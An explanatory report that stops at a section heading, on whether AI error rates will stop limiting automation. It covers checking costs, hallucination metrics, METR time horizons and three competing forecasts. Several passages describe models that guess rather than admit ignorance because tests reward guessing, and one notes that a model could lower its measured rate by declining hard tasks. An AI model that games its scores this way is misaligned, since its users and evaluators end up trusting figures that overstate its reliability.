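# Are AI's Reliability Limits on Automation Temporary? Evidence from Hallucination Rates and Agent Task Horizons

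## What reliability brakes are and which trends might release them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of office work, from drafting reports to keeping accounts, but they sometimes make mistakes, which cause losses when nobody catches them. The *reliability brake* is the slowing of automation caused by AI errors and by the time and money spent preventing, finding and repairing them. How strong the brake is and how long it will last matter for economic forecasts, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity only slightly over ten years. Unreliability, including the burden of checking, was also the most common concern among users in a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

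Much of the question now depends on *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, an agent might reconcile a company's supplier invoices. Suppliers send bills in different formats, and the agent must match each one to an entry in the company's record of what it owes and has paid, then explain or correct any differences. This is fiddly because supplier names vary between documents and a payment may fall in a different month from its invoice.

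### Why being right most of the time may save little

Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to reconcile an invoice by hand, and an AI agent gets 90 of every 100 right. Nothing marks the ten wrong ones, so the clerk has to check all 100. The time or money spent finding out whether an output is right is the *checking cost*. If each check takes four minutes, because the clerk must open the bill and trace the payment again, then 100 invoices need 400 minutes of checking and 60 minutes of redoing. Doing them all by hand would take 600 minutes, so the agent saves less than a quarter of the labour.

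*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) expresses the same sum as a formula. In simplified notation, handing a task to AI costs A + V + (1 − p) × d × W, where A is the cost of running the AI, V is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the AI is right, d is the chance that the check catches an error, and W is the cost of having a worker redo the task. A deeper check raises both d and V. Recomputing the figures or consulting an expert, for example, catches more errors than a glance but costs more.

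While the clerk still has to check the invoices, a more accurate agent saves only a little more time. At 99% accuracy, the redoing falls from 60 minutes to 6, but the 400 minutes of checking remain, so the total saving is still only about a third. Faster checking saves much more time. If the clerk could check an invoice in one minute, even the 90% agent would save almost three quarters of the time. This may be why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people could check these in seconds.

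Checking can also take up all the time that AI saves. In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The tools dated from early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to today's tools, but the mechanism is the same as in the formula.

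The remaining way to save labour is to stop checking, and whether that makes sense depends on what a missed error costs. The formula counts only the worker's effort, not the company's loss when a duplicate payment gets past the clerk. If correcting a wrong payment costs the company as much as 400 minutes of work, a four-minute check that catches every error is worthwhile when more than about one invoice in 100 is wrong. If correcting it costs as much as 4,000 minutes of work, the check is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about one in 1,000.

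People often count reliability at this level in *nines*: 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three. A job's *success threshold* is the success rate it requires. The term also covers the success rate at which a tester reads off a result. On these invented but plausible figures, unchecked invoice work has a threshold of two or three nines. Other work has a much higher threshold. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

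### Four ways for the invoice agent to go wrong

An error rate of 10% can include quite different kinds of error. One is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, the agent might write in its summary that a supplier has issued a credit note when none exists. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the persistence of hallucinations largely to how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates on three attempts, all wrong.

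An agent can also fail a task without inventing any facts, for example by reading every bill correctly but leaving a dozen unmatched. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 bookkeeping tasks written by accounting experts, including reconciling accounts and entering supplier bills. Each task had a checklist of about 14 points on average. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the points, but a company can't file a reconciliation with half its points missing.

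Agents can also succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Benchek and colleagues ran every model eight times on every task. The highest share of tasks that any model got entirely right at least once was 21.5%, and the highest share that any model got right all eight times was 2.6%. For an accounts department, this lack of *consistency*, meaning the same result when a task is repeated, is a separate problem from the average score. If the agent failed on all foreign-currency invoices and no others, the manager could send those to the clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The manager can't divide the work this way if the agent fails on a different tenth of the invoices each time. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent with 60% accuracy is far easier to manage if it reliably succeeds on a fixed set of tasks.

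The cost of an error is hardest to estimate when nobody notices it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that matched supplier invoices to expense records in eight steps. While extracting data from the invoices, it left out the invoice numbers. The later steps can still produce a reconciliation after such an omission, but the company can't use invoice numbers to spot a bill that arrives twice. Here a separate AI reviewer caught the omission, and the repair took four rounds. Automatic detection is patchy even when the arithmetic is easy. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test of accounting across many documents, 60% of invoices whose subtotal and tax did not add up to the stated total were detected.

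These problems overlap, but progress on one doesn't necessarily carry over to the others. For example, a model that never invented a credit note could still drop invoice numbers.

### Assisting a worker and automating a task

How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether a person checks its work before it has consequences. In the economic model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), AI *augments* a step if a person verifies its output and *automates* the step if nobody does. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a survey where experienced workers rated AI output from 1 to 9. A score of 4 to 6 meant "useful with edits" and counted as help for a worker. Only a score of 7 or more, for output that a manager could use as delivered, counted as potential automation.

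A wrong match is only an annoyance when a clerk catches it, but it leads to a payment if no clerk is there. Rabanser and colleagues therefore judge that a 90% success rate, with no way to predict the failures, may be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent working on its own. They credit human review for the wide use of AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

Automation also requires more reliability because errors compound. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, the gain from automation comes from letting AI run through several steps in a row, with a person verifying only the last. Checking a finished report takes the same effort whether the AI wrote only the text or also did the analysis, so a longer chain spreads one check over more work. But every step has to be right. Suppose the invoice job has eight steps, errors occur independently at each step, and later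 steps don't fix earlier ones. At 95% success per step, the whole job succeeds 66% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 92% of the time, and at 99.9%, just over 99% of the time. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic, but agents are least likely to catch errors that are hard to notice, like the missing invoice numbers.

### Two trends that might release the brake

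One trend that could weaken the brake is that models may state falsehoods less often. The usual measure is the *hallucination rate*, the share of answers that are false, though tests differ in which answers they count. A lower rate leaves the clerk with fewer errors to repair. *Abstention*, when a model declines to answer because it does not know, may help even more. An invoice that the agent sets aside as unclear still needs the clerk's six minutes, but the clerk knows which invoice to look at. If the agent reliably sets aside the unclear invoices, the rest need less checking.

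The other trend is in the length of task that agents can finish. The standard record is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate. It measures the difficulty of the task, which the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. People nearly always quote the horizon for 50% success. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the later model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities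 are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities they track were also getting harder to measure.

A twelve-hour horizon at 50% means a model has roughly even odds of completing a twelve-hour task, and few employers would hand over a job at those odds. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when the best models could supposedly do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer was the success threshold, since the one-hour horizon shrank to about 15 minutes at 80% success. Another part was context, because a model cannot write a follow-up to last week's conversation if it has no record of it.

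The average also hides how unevenly failures are spread across tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely give GPT-5 the tasks in the first group if there were a way to identify them beforehand. METR warns against concluding from an eight-hour horizon that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software and related fields and have clear, automatically scored goals. The human times used to measure task length are also closer to those of a newcomer than of someone who knows the company.

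The choice of threshold can matter even more in other kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues studied text-based tasks from across the US economy and estimated that by the second quarter of 2024, leading models succeeded 60% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. At 80% success, the feasible task length never exceeded about five minutes through the third quarter of 2025. The gap is large because success in their data falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest rise in the threshold eliminates most of the feasible length.

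The 50% figure can still be useful. An agent that fails half the time can be worth running when its work takes almost no effort to check, as when a program either passes its tests or does not. But whether a job can pass from a person to an AI depends on how reliable the work must be and how much effort it takes to check, and the 50% horizon doesn't measure either.

### Telling a temporary brake from a ceiling

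The reliability brake is a *temporary feature* if it weakens at a measurable rate as models improve, and a *durable ceiling* if it limits automation for decades because it weakens very slowly or not at all. To test which it is, we can fix a job, a standard of correctness and a success threshold, then track the error rate and the cost of checking each piece of work across model generations. The brake lifts when the error rate falls below what the threshold allows, so that checking can stop, or when checking becomes so cheap that it hardly matters. If either trend would lift the brake within about twenty years, the brake is temporary; otherwise, it is a ceiling. Twenty years is a convention, but the answer often doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. For example, raising reliability from 90% to 99.9% means cutting errors a hundredfold, or between six and seven halvings, which takes about seven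 years if errors halve every year and more than sixty if they halve every decade.

In a survey by Mertens and colleagues, the share of AI outputs that were not usable as delivered halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Leading models failed on roughly 30% of tasks in late 2025, and at a constant pace it would take 11 to 14 years to bring that down to 1%. Their own fitted curve projects near-perfect success, at the quality of an average worker, by about 2035. On the twenty-year test, that makes reliability a temporary brake. However, the estimate could be too fast or too slow. They consider continued progress at this pace a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow, but their data stop before the much stronger agents of 2026. The data also provide the least guidance on the final approach to 100%, where the projection depends most on the shape of the curve.

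Adoption is a poor measure for this test. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, better AI may change little for a while and then lead firms to automate a whole run of steps at once, when a longer chain becomes worth the risk. A company that still employs all its invoice clerks is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on automation.

Running the test separately for each kind of error also helps, because the average can fall while one kind stays where it is. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) compared twelve stronger agents with eight weaker ones at building financial models in spreadsheets. The stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building and delivering the spreadsheet, but they made no fewer misreadings or errors of professional judgment, and those two causes accounted for 85% of their faulty attempts. This is only a hint, because it compares different models instead of following a trend over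 time. If the pattern holds across generations of models, though, the brake would lift for the mechanical part of invoice work but not for deciding whether a disputed charge is fair.

Catalini and colleagues make the most direct case for a ceiling. They argue that the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of verifying it does not, because verification depends on human time and experience. They also doubt that AI can take over the checking, since an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. Both claims can be tested by tracking the clerk's four minutes per invoice, which will stay about the same from one generation of checking tools to the next if the claims are right. Even then, the ceiling would hold only for work whose error rate stays too high to leave unchecked.

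## Three answers: a passing phase, a lasting ceiling, or a brake that lifts unevenly

Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of human checking puts a ceiling on automation. Most of the dispute, however, is about whether agents will keep making so many errors that somebody has to check their work. Some researchers expect errors to become rare within a few years as models improve. Others think reliability improves much more slowly than ability and will hold back automation for a long time, perhaps decades. A third group expects errors to disappear first from work that a computer can check and later from work that depends on judgment. Some people accept a premise from one camp and a conclusion from another.

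### A passing phase

The case that these limits are a passing phase starts from how fast capability has grown. According to Cotra, who now works at METR, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to a full working week in about three years.

The next premise is that horizons at different success thresholds rise together. The models Ho described had a one-hour horizon at 50% success but only a 15-minute horizon at 80%. If both horizons double at the same rate, the 80% horizon is only two doublings behind, so an employer who needs 80% success has to wait a little over a year longer than one who can accept 50%. With a stricter threshold, the wait would be longer. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are too flawed to use, but he grants that the 80% horizon has improved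 at a similar rate to the 50% one, from a much lower level.

People who hold this view also point to the record of AI forecasts, most of which were too low. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18.

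| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
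| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores than most forecasters on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and his predictions were still far too low. He gives two reasons. First, progress sped up after 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for a while and then climb quickly.

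Most rows in the table show what AI can do, and only the 80% horizon includes a reliability requirement. Todd did better on that row, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A strong reliability brake would produce that result, but so would slow adoption for other reasons.

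Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario published in 2025, AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

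Cotra's forecast shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the best model's 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she allowed for a possible speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about twelve hours. By 5 March she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could still be measured.

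The tasks behind that revision also show the gap between ability and reliability. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Cotra also thinks that very long horizons may matter less than they seem to, because long projects usually consist of shorter tasks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers, dividing a project of any size into pieces and passing them to other agents. She doubts that this will fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. The argument depends on agents being consistent, because agents that finished each piece only half the time would leave the managers with a great deal of repair work.

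Trends alone don't explain why errors should become rare. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discusses a possible mechanism. Narayanan had described a "capability-reliability gap": agents can do many things that they can't do reliably. Cotra replied that the gap may come from one or two missing capabilities, above all noticing and correcting one's own errors and learning from few examples. Once models reach human level at these, she argued, developers might not have to add nines of reliability one at a time. An invoice agent that noticed it had left out the invoice numbers would go back and add them, even if nobody had trained it on that mistake.

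She also suggested that developers might get there by training agents to catch their own mistakes, then giving them huge amounts of practice in games, code and other settings where practice is easy to provide. If the skill carries over, an agent might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Those numbers were illustrative, and the argument could fail because practice in such settings may not transfer to messier ones.

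### A lasting ceiling

Narayanan, his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor and the postdoctoral researcher Stephan Rabanser make the best-known case on the other side. Their *New Paper* first distinguishes reliability from accuracy. Accuracy is how often an agent fails, while reliability covers whether the failures recur on the same tasks, whether a small change of wording triggers them, whether the agent gives warning, and how much damage they do. In their tests, accuracy rose substantially over 18 months of model releases, but reliability rose only modestly.

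A very accurate agent might not need to be reliable in this wider sense, because nobody would mind a few unpredictable failures. Their next premise is that for high-stakes autonomous work, "few" means between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100,000 (three to five nines), and that agents built on language models are not on track to reach that level.

They also expect each additional nine of reliability to take about as much work as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For this reason, they reject a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, which would reach 100% in about three years.

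This premise is compatible with the passing-phase view. If each nine takes the same effort and developers put in the same effort every year, the failure rate falls exponentially. The brake would then be temporary, provided that each nine comes quickly enough.

Narayanan expects a slow pace because agents have to learn much of a job by doing it. In the debate with Cotra, he argued that agents can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so by working on real tasks inside real organisations. For example, an agent may have to handle a supplier's bills to find out that they always arrive a month late. The cost of errors slows this learning further, because companies don't want an agent to learn on live payments. Narayanan thought the cost of errors explained why AI research tools, which only write a report, were more useful at the time than shopping agents, which spend money.

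He said an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would change his mind, even if it were slow and expensive because it triple-checked everything. He called this "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long, but he had seen no sign in 2025 that more computing power alone could produce such an agent. Strong transfer from games to open-ended work would also count against his view.

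"Ceiling" is a stronger word than these researchers use. Narayanan said in the debate that he thought closing the gap would most likely take a long time, but that this wasn't logically necessary. In their later article, Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability to remain a barrier unless developers work on it as a separate goal. They list three ways they could be wrong: their choice of measures is partly subjective, accuracy may rise so high that the rest stops mattering, and reliability may improve fast enough even if it improves more slowly than accuracy.

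Witkin goes further in Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026. He argues that AI is unreliable now and will probably stay so, though he says nobody can defend the second claim with real confidence. To support the first claim, he collects ten recent tests of realistic work. On TaxBench, a set of real tax tasks, the best model was right 78% of the time on a single attempt but got only 29% of tasks right on all five attempts. That is about what would happen if every task had the same 22% risk of failure on each attempt, which is the worst case for a manager deciding which tasks to hand over. On AA-Briefcase, which sets long projects from fields such as banking and product management, the best score was 3%.

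Low scores on new tests are weak evidence about the future, however. By Todd's reasoning about logarithmic progress, 3% could come just before a steep climb. Witkin's argument about the future therefore depends on what drives improvement:

- Accuracy on standard tests has risen roughly in a straight line while computing power has grown exponentially. He puts the growth in effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, at about 10,000-fold in four years.
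- That growth may not last, because data centres are running into limits on finance and electricity.
- Much of the progress since late 2024 came from a kind of training that works well in mathematics and programming but, he argues, poorly in most other fields.
- Scores on two tests closer to reliability, one of factual accuracy and one of customer support at a bank, mostly rose more slowly than a general index of AI ability.

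Witkin concludes from these that AI is unlikely to displace most white-collar work in the foreseeable future. The comparison between tests is the weakest step in his argument, because both of the slower tests mainly measure how often a model gets a task right. They may therefore show that some work is harder for AI, rather than that reliability lags ability on the same work. Witkin acknowledges that the two tests don't cover every aspect of reliability.

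In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) also disputes the passing-phase view. He accepts that the benchmark curves are steep but argues that they measure the wrong work. Tests that a computer can mark need tasks with clear right answers, so designers choose neater problems than people meet in their jobs. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that agents' horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark trends imply and are growing more slowly. If he is right, Cotra's doublings may be real but of little use to an employer predicting when an agent can take over a job. Slow enough growth in these horizons would count as a ceiling under the twenty-year test.

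### A brake that lifts unevenly

The third view starts from how developers train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The method needs a score that is easy to produce and trustworthy. An agent can practise balancing accounts millions of times because a program can confirm that a reconciliation balances, but no program can confirm that a compromise over a disputed charge was fair to both sides.

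In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that traditional software automates what programmers can specify, while AI automates what people can verify. A task suits this kind of training if the model can practise it and get a score for each attempt. He expects rapid progress on such tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts, and slower progress on creative and strategic work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. For these slower tasks, developers have to rely on weaker methods such as imitation, or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over.

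In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, another AI researcher, Jason Wei, turned the idea into a rule: how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He also points out that people can make some tasks easier to check. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers would help someone mark answers to "name a Dutch footballer", although an obscure name would still take some research. Similarly, if a company records which purchase order each invoice belongs to, a program could check a match that once needed a clerk.

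AI errors would hold back automation less in work that is easy to check, because developers can more easily train models to make fewer errors and the remaining errors are easier to find. Work that is hard to check gets neither benefit. If this is right, average figures for AI reliability will mislead almost everyone, because they combine jobs where errors hardly hold back automation anymore with jobs where they hold it back almost as much as before.

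Some of the evidence fits this view. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a later post in which Karpathy contrasted two OpenAI products available at the same time. The voice assistant got simple questions wrong, while the company's best coding agent could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire codebase. Karpathy partly attributed the coding agent's progress to the automatic rewards available in programming. The comparison is loose, because the voice assistant ran on a much older model.

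Narayanan's group found a more systematic difference. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely at all on open-ended tasks. This supports the claim that progress is uneven, but not necessarily Karpathy's explanation. Computers can score both of the group's tests, so the difference may come from how tightly each setting limits what an agent can do.

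Gus Skorburg proposes a variant in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) that centers on limiting the setting. His model is the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which began with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out on a grid and the weather was predictably sunny. Its cars were reliable enough to operate in these conditions, and doing so gave the company the data to improve them for harder places. By June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg expects most routes to reliable AI to involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do. For example, an accounts department might have AI process only bills in a standard format and send the rest to a clerk.

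Waymo's history also fits Narayanan's view. The company worked on self-driving cars for more than a decade before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and it did much of its learning on real roads.

Witkin accepts the premise about checkable work but draws a gloomier conclusion. AI companies are now building practice environments for office tasks such as financial modelling, which could extend the fast progress beyond mathematics and code, but he sees two obstacles. Many office tasks have no agreed right answer, and users can legitimately disagree about what a good result looks like. Businesses also change, so an expensive round of training may be out of date before it pays off, which he calls a possible game of whack-a-mole in the Arachne essay. Cotra hopes instead that skills will transfer. If practice on code teaches a model to notice its own mistakes in general, reliability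 will also rise in work that nobody can score, and the unevenness will fade.

### Five questions that divide the three views

Much of this disagreement is about facts that people can measure, or at least estimate.

1. **Are models inventing fewer facts?** If the brake is a passing phase, hallucination rates should fall steadily from one generation of models to the next, or models should abstain more when they don't know. If it lifts unevenly, the fall should be steepest where a model can look up the answer in a document.

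2. **Are agents that succeed half the time on long tasks becoming dependable?** The passing-phase argument needs the 80% horizon to keep pace with the 50% horizon, and needs something similar to hold at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues would add that a high success rate isn't enough if an agent fails on different tasks each time and gives no warning.

3. **Do test results carry over to real work?** Naam thinks they mostly don't. Cotra's caveat that METR's latest estimates are noisy is a smaller concern, because a noisy measure of the right thing can still show a trend.

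4. **What do the last few points of reliability cost?** The answer depends on how long each nine takes and how much computing power, training data and human effort it uses. Self-correction could make the nines much cheaper, as Cotra suggests, while a need to learn on the job would keep them expensive.

5. **How much reliability does automation need?** The figure of three to five nines applies to autonomous work with high stakes. If most jobs need much less, agents could take over a large part of the economy while still falling far short of it. If most jobs contain at least one step where a mistake is costly and hard to notice, the demanding figure could apply to ordinary office work too.

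## Whether models are inventing fewer facts

Leading models give fewer false answers to factual questions than they did in 2025, mainly because they know more. Only some have also become more likely to say they don't know. Published figures obscure this because testers use "hallucination rate" for at least three different fractions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three fractions with one name

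Some tests give the model a text to work from. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising business documents, has run a well-known one since 2023. Each model summarises thousands of articles using only what the article contains, and a second AI model scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the article supports it. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara's rate is:

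*hallucinated summaries ÷ summaries written*

Vectara doesn't count articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hard ones. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarises.

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, gives the model nothing to read. It consists of short questions with one right answer, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The rate here is:

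*wrong answers ÷ all questions*

An abstention lowers this rate just as much as a right answer does.

AA-Omniscience also tests memory, with questions hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" without a figure counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

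*wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)*

This fraction excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is 1% by SimpleQA's formula and 100% by AA-Omniscience's.

### What a 70% rate means

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, answers 68% of questions correctly on the current version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its hallucination rate is about 70%, which means that it gives a false answer to about 70% of the questions it doesn't get right. Those questions make up 32% of the test, so it gives false answers to about 22% of all questions. Its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, which matches 68 minus 22.

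Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a higher net score, 54. Those two numbers imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and just under 5% wrong. It gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but it declines most of the questions it can't answer. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which has a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48.

| Model | AA-Omniscience rate | Right, per 100 questions | False, per 100 questions | Partly right or declined | False, as a share of right and false answers |
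|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 70% | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |

The last column is the closest to what a user would notice. When Fable 5.1 gives an answer on this test, it is wrong about one time in four, compared with about one time in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Other leading models were just as far apart in autumn 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its launch in November, though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for the share of questions it got right. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, so it can't have answered more than 4% of all the questions wrongly, however few it got right.

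AA-Omniscience's rate can rise when a model learns something, which complicates reading trends in it. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines ten. Its rate rises to 67%, even though it gives no more false answers than before. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely, together with the share it declines, is usually a better guide to how far to trust it.

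### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing true statements with the simpler job of telling them from false ones. A model that produced only true statements could also do the simpler job, because it would give every false statement a very low probability. So wherever a model can't tell true from false, it will also produce falsehoods. Under their assumptions, its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler job.

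Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as how to spell a plural. Others are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, which a model has to guess unless it saw the date in training. The argument implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on a classic statistical result that when many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. It holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

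The number on a supplier's credit note and the title of an academic's thesis are also arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

Later training could teach a model to decline in such cases, but guessing always raises its expected score on tests that don't penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. If p is the chance of being right, a guess earns p − k × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and more than 90% sure when the penalty is nine points.

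Kalai and colleagues want the main tests of ability to use penalties like this and state them in the instructions. They think a few separate hallucination tests won't change much while dozens of better-known tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has moved its prominent overall index some way in this direction. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10% of the index now depends on how many AA-Omniscience questions a model gets right, and another 5% on how low its hallucination rate is. Most of the index's other tests still give no credit for admitting ignorance.

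### Do the inevitability proofs set a limit?

If false answers come from bad incentives, better incentives should reduce them. Some theorists have proved that hallucination is inevitable. Their proofs are sound but depend on definitions that leave little room for declining to answer, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting limit than they seem.

The best-known result, an earlier version of the birthday argument, is in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For a model that generates text, this roughly means producing each kind of statement as often as it occurs in the world's documents. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model calibrated in this sense must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text.

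According to *Innovation* (2026), the proof assumes that the model produces statements without a prompt, so it has no question to decline. The proof also defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the documents could produce, and a hallucination as any other statement. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

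Other proofs use computability theory, the study of what computer programs can compute, to show that for any model, someone could construct a question it fails to answer correctly. In these proofs, any output other than the correct answer counts as a hallucination, even "I don't know". They therefore show that no model can know everything, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must state falsehoods.

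Kalai and Vempala also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the two results don't come from rival groups. There, they and their colleagues accept that pretraining produces errors but argue that a finished model doesn't have to keep them. Their counterexample is a program that uses a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but hardly anyone would want to use it. So the proofs don't set a minimum rate of false answers for a model that can decline to answer. They do suggest that a model can achieve a low rate only by answering fewer questions, unless it can identify very accurately which questions it would answer correctly.

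### How the rates have changed

Testers replace their questions when models get too good at them, so only hallucination rates from the same version of a test are worth comparing over time.

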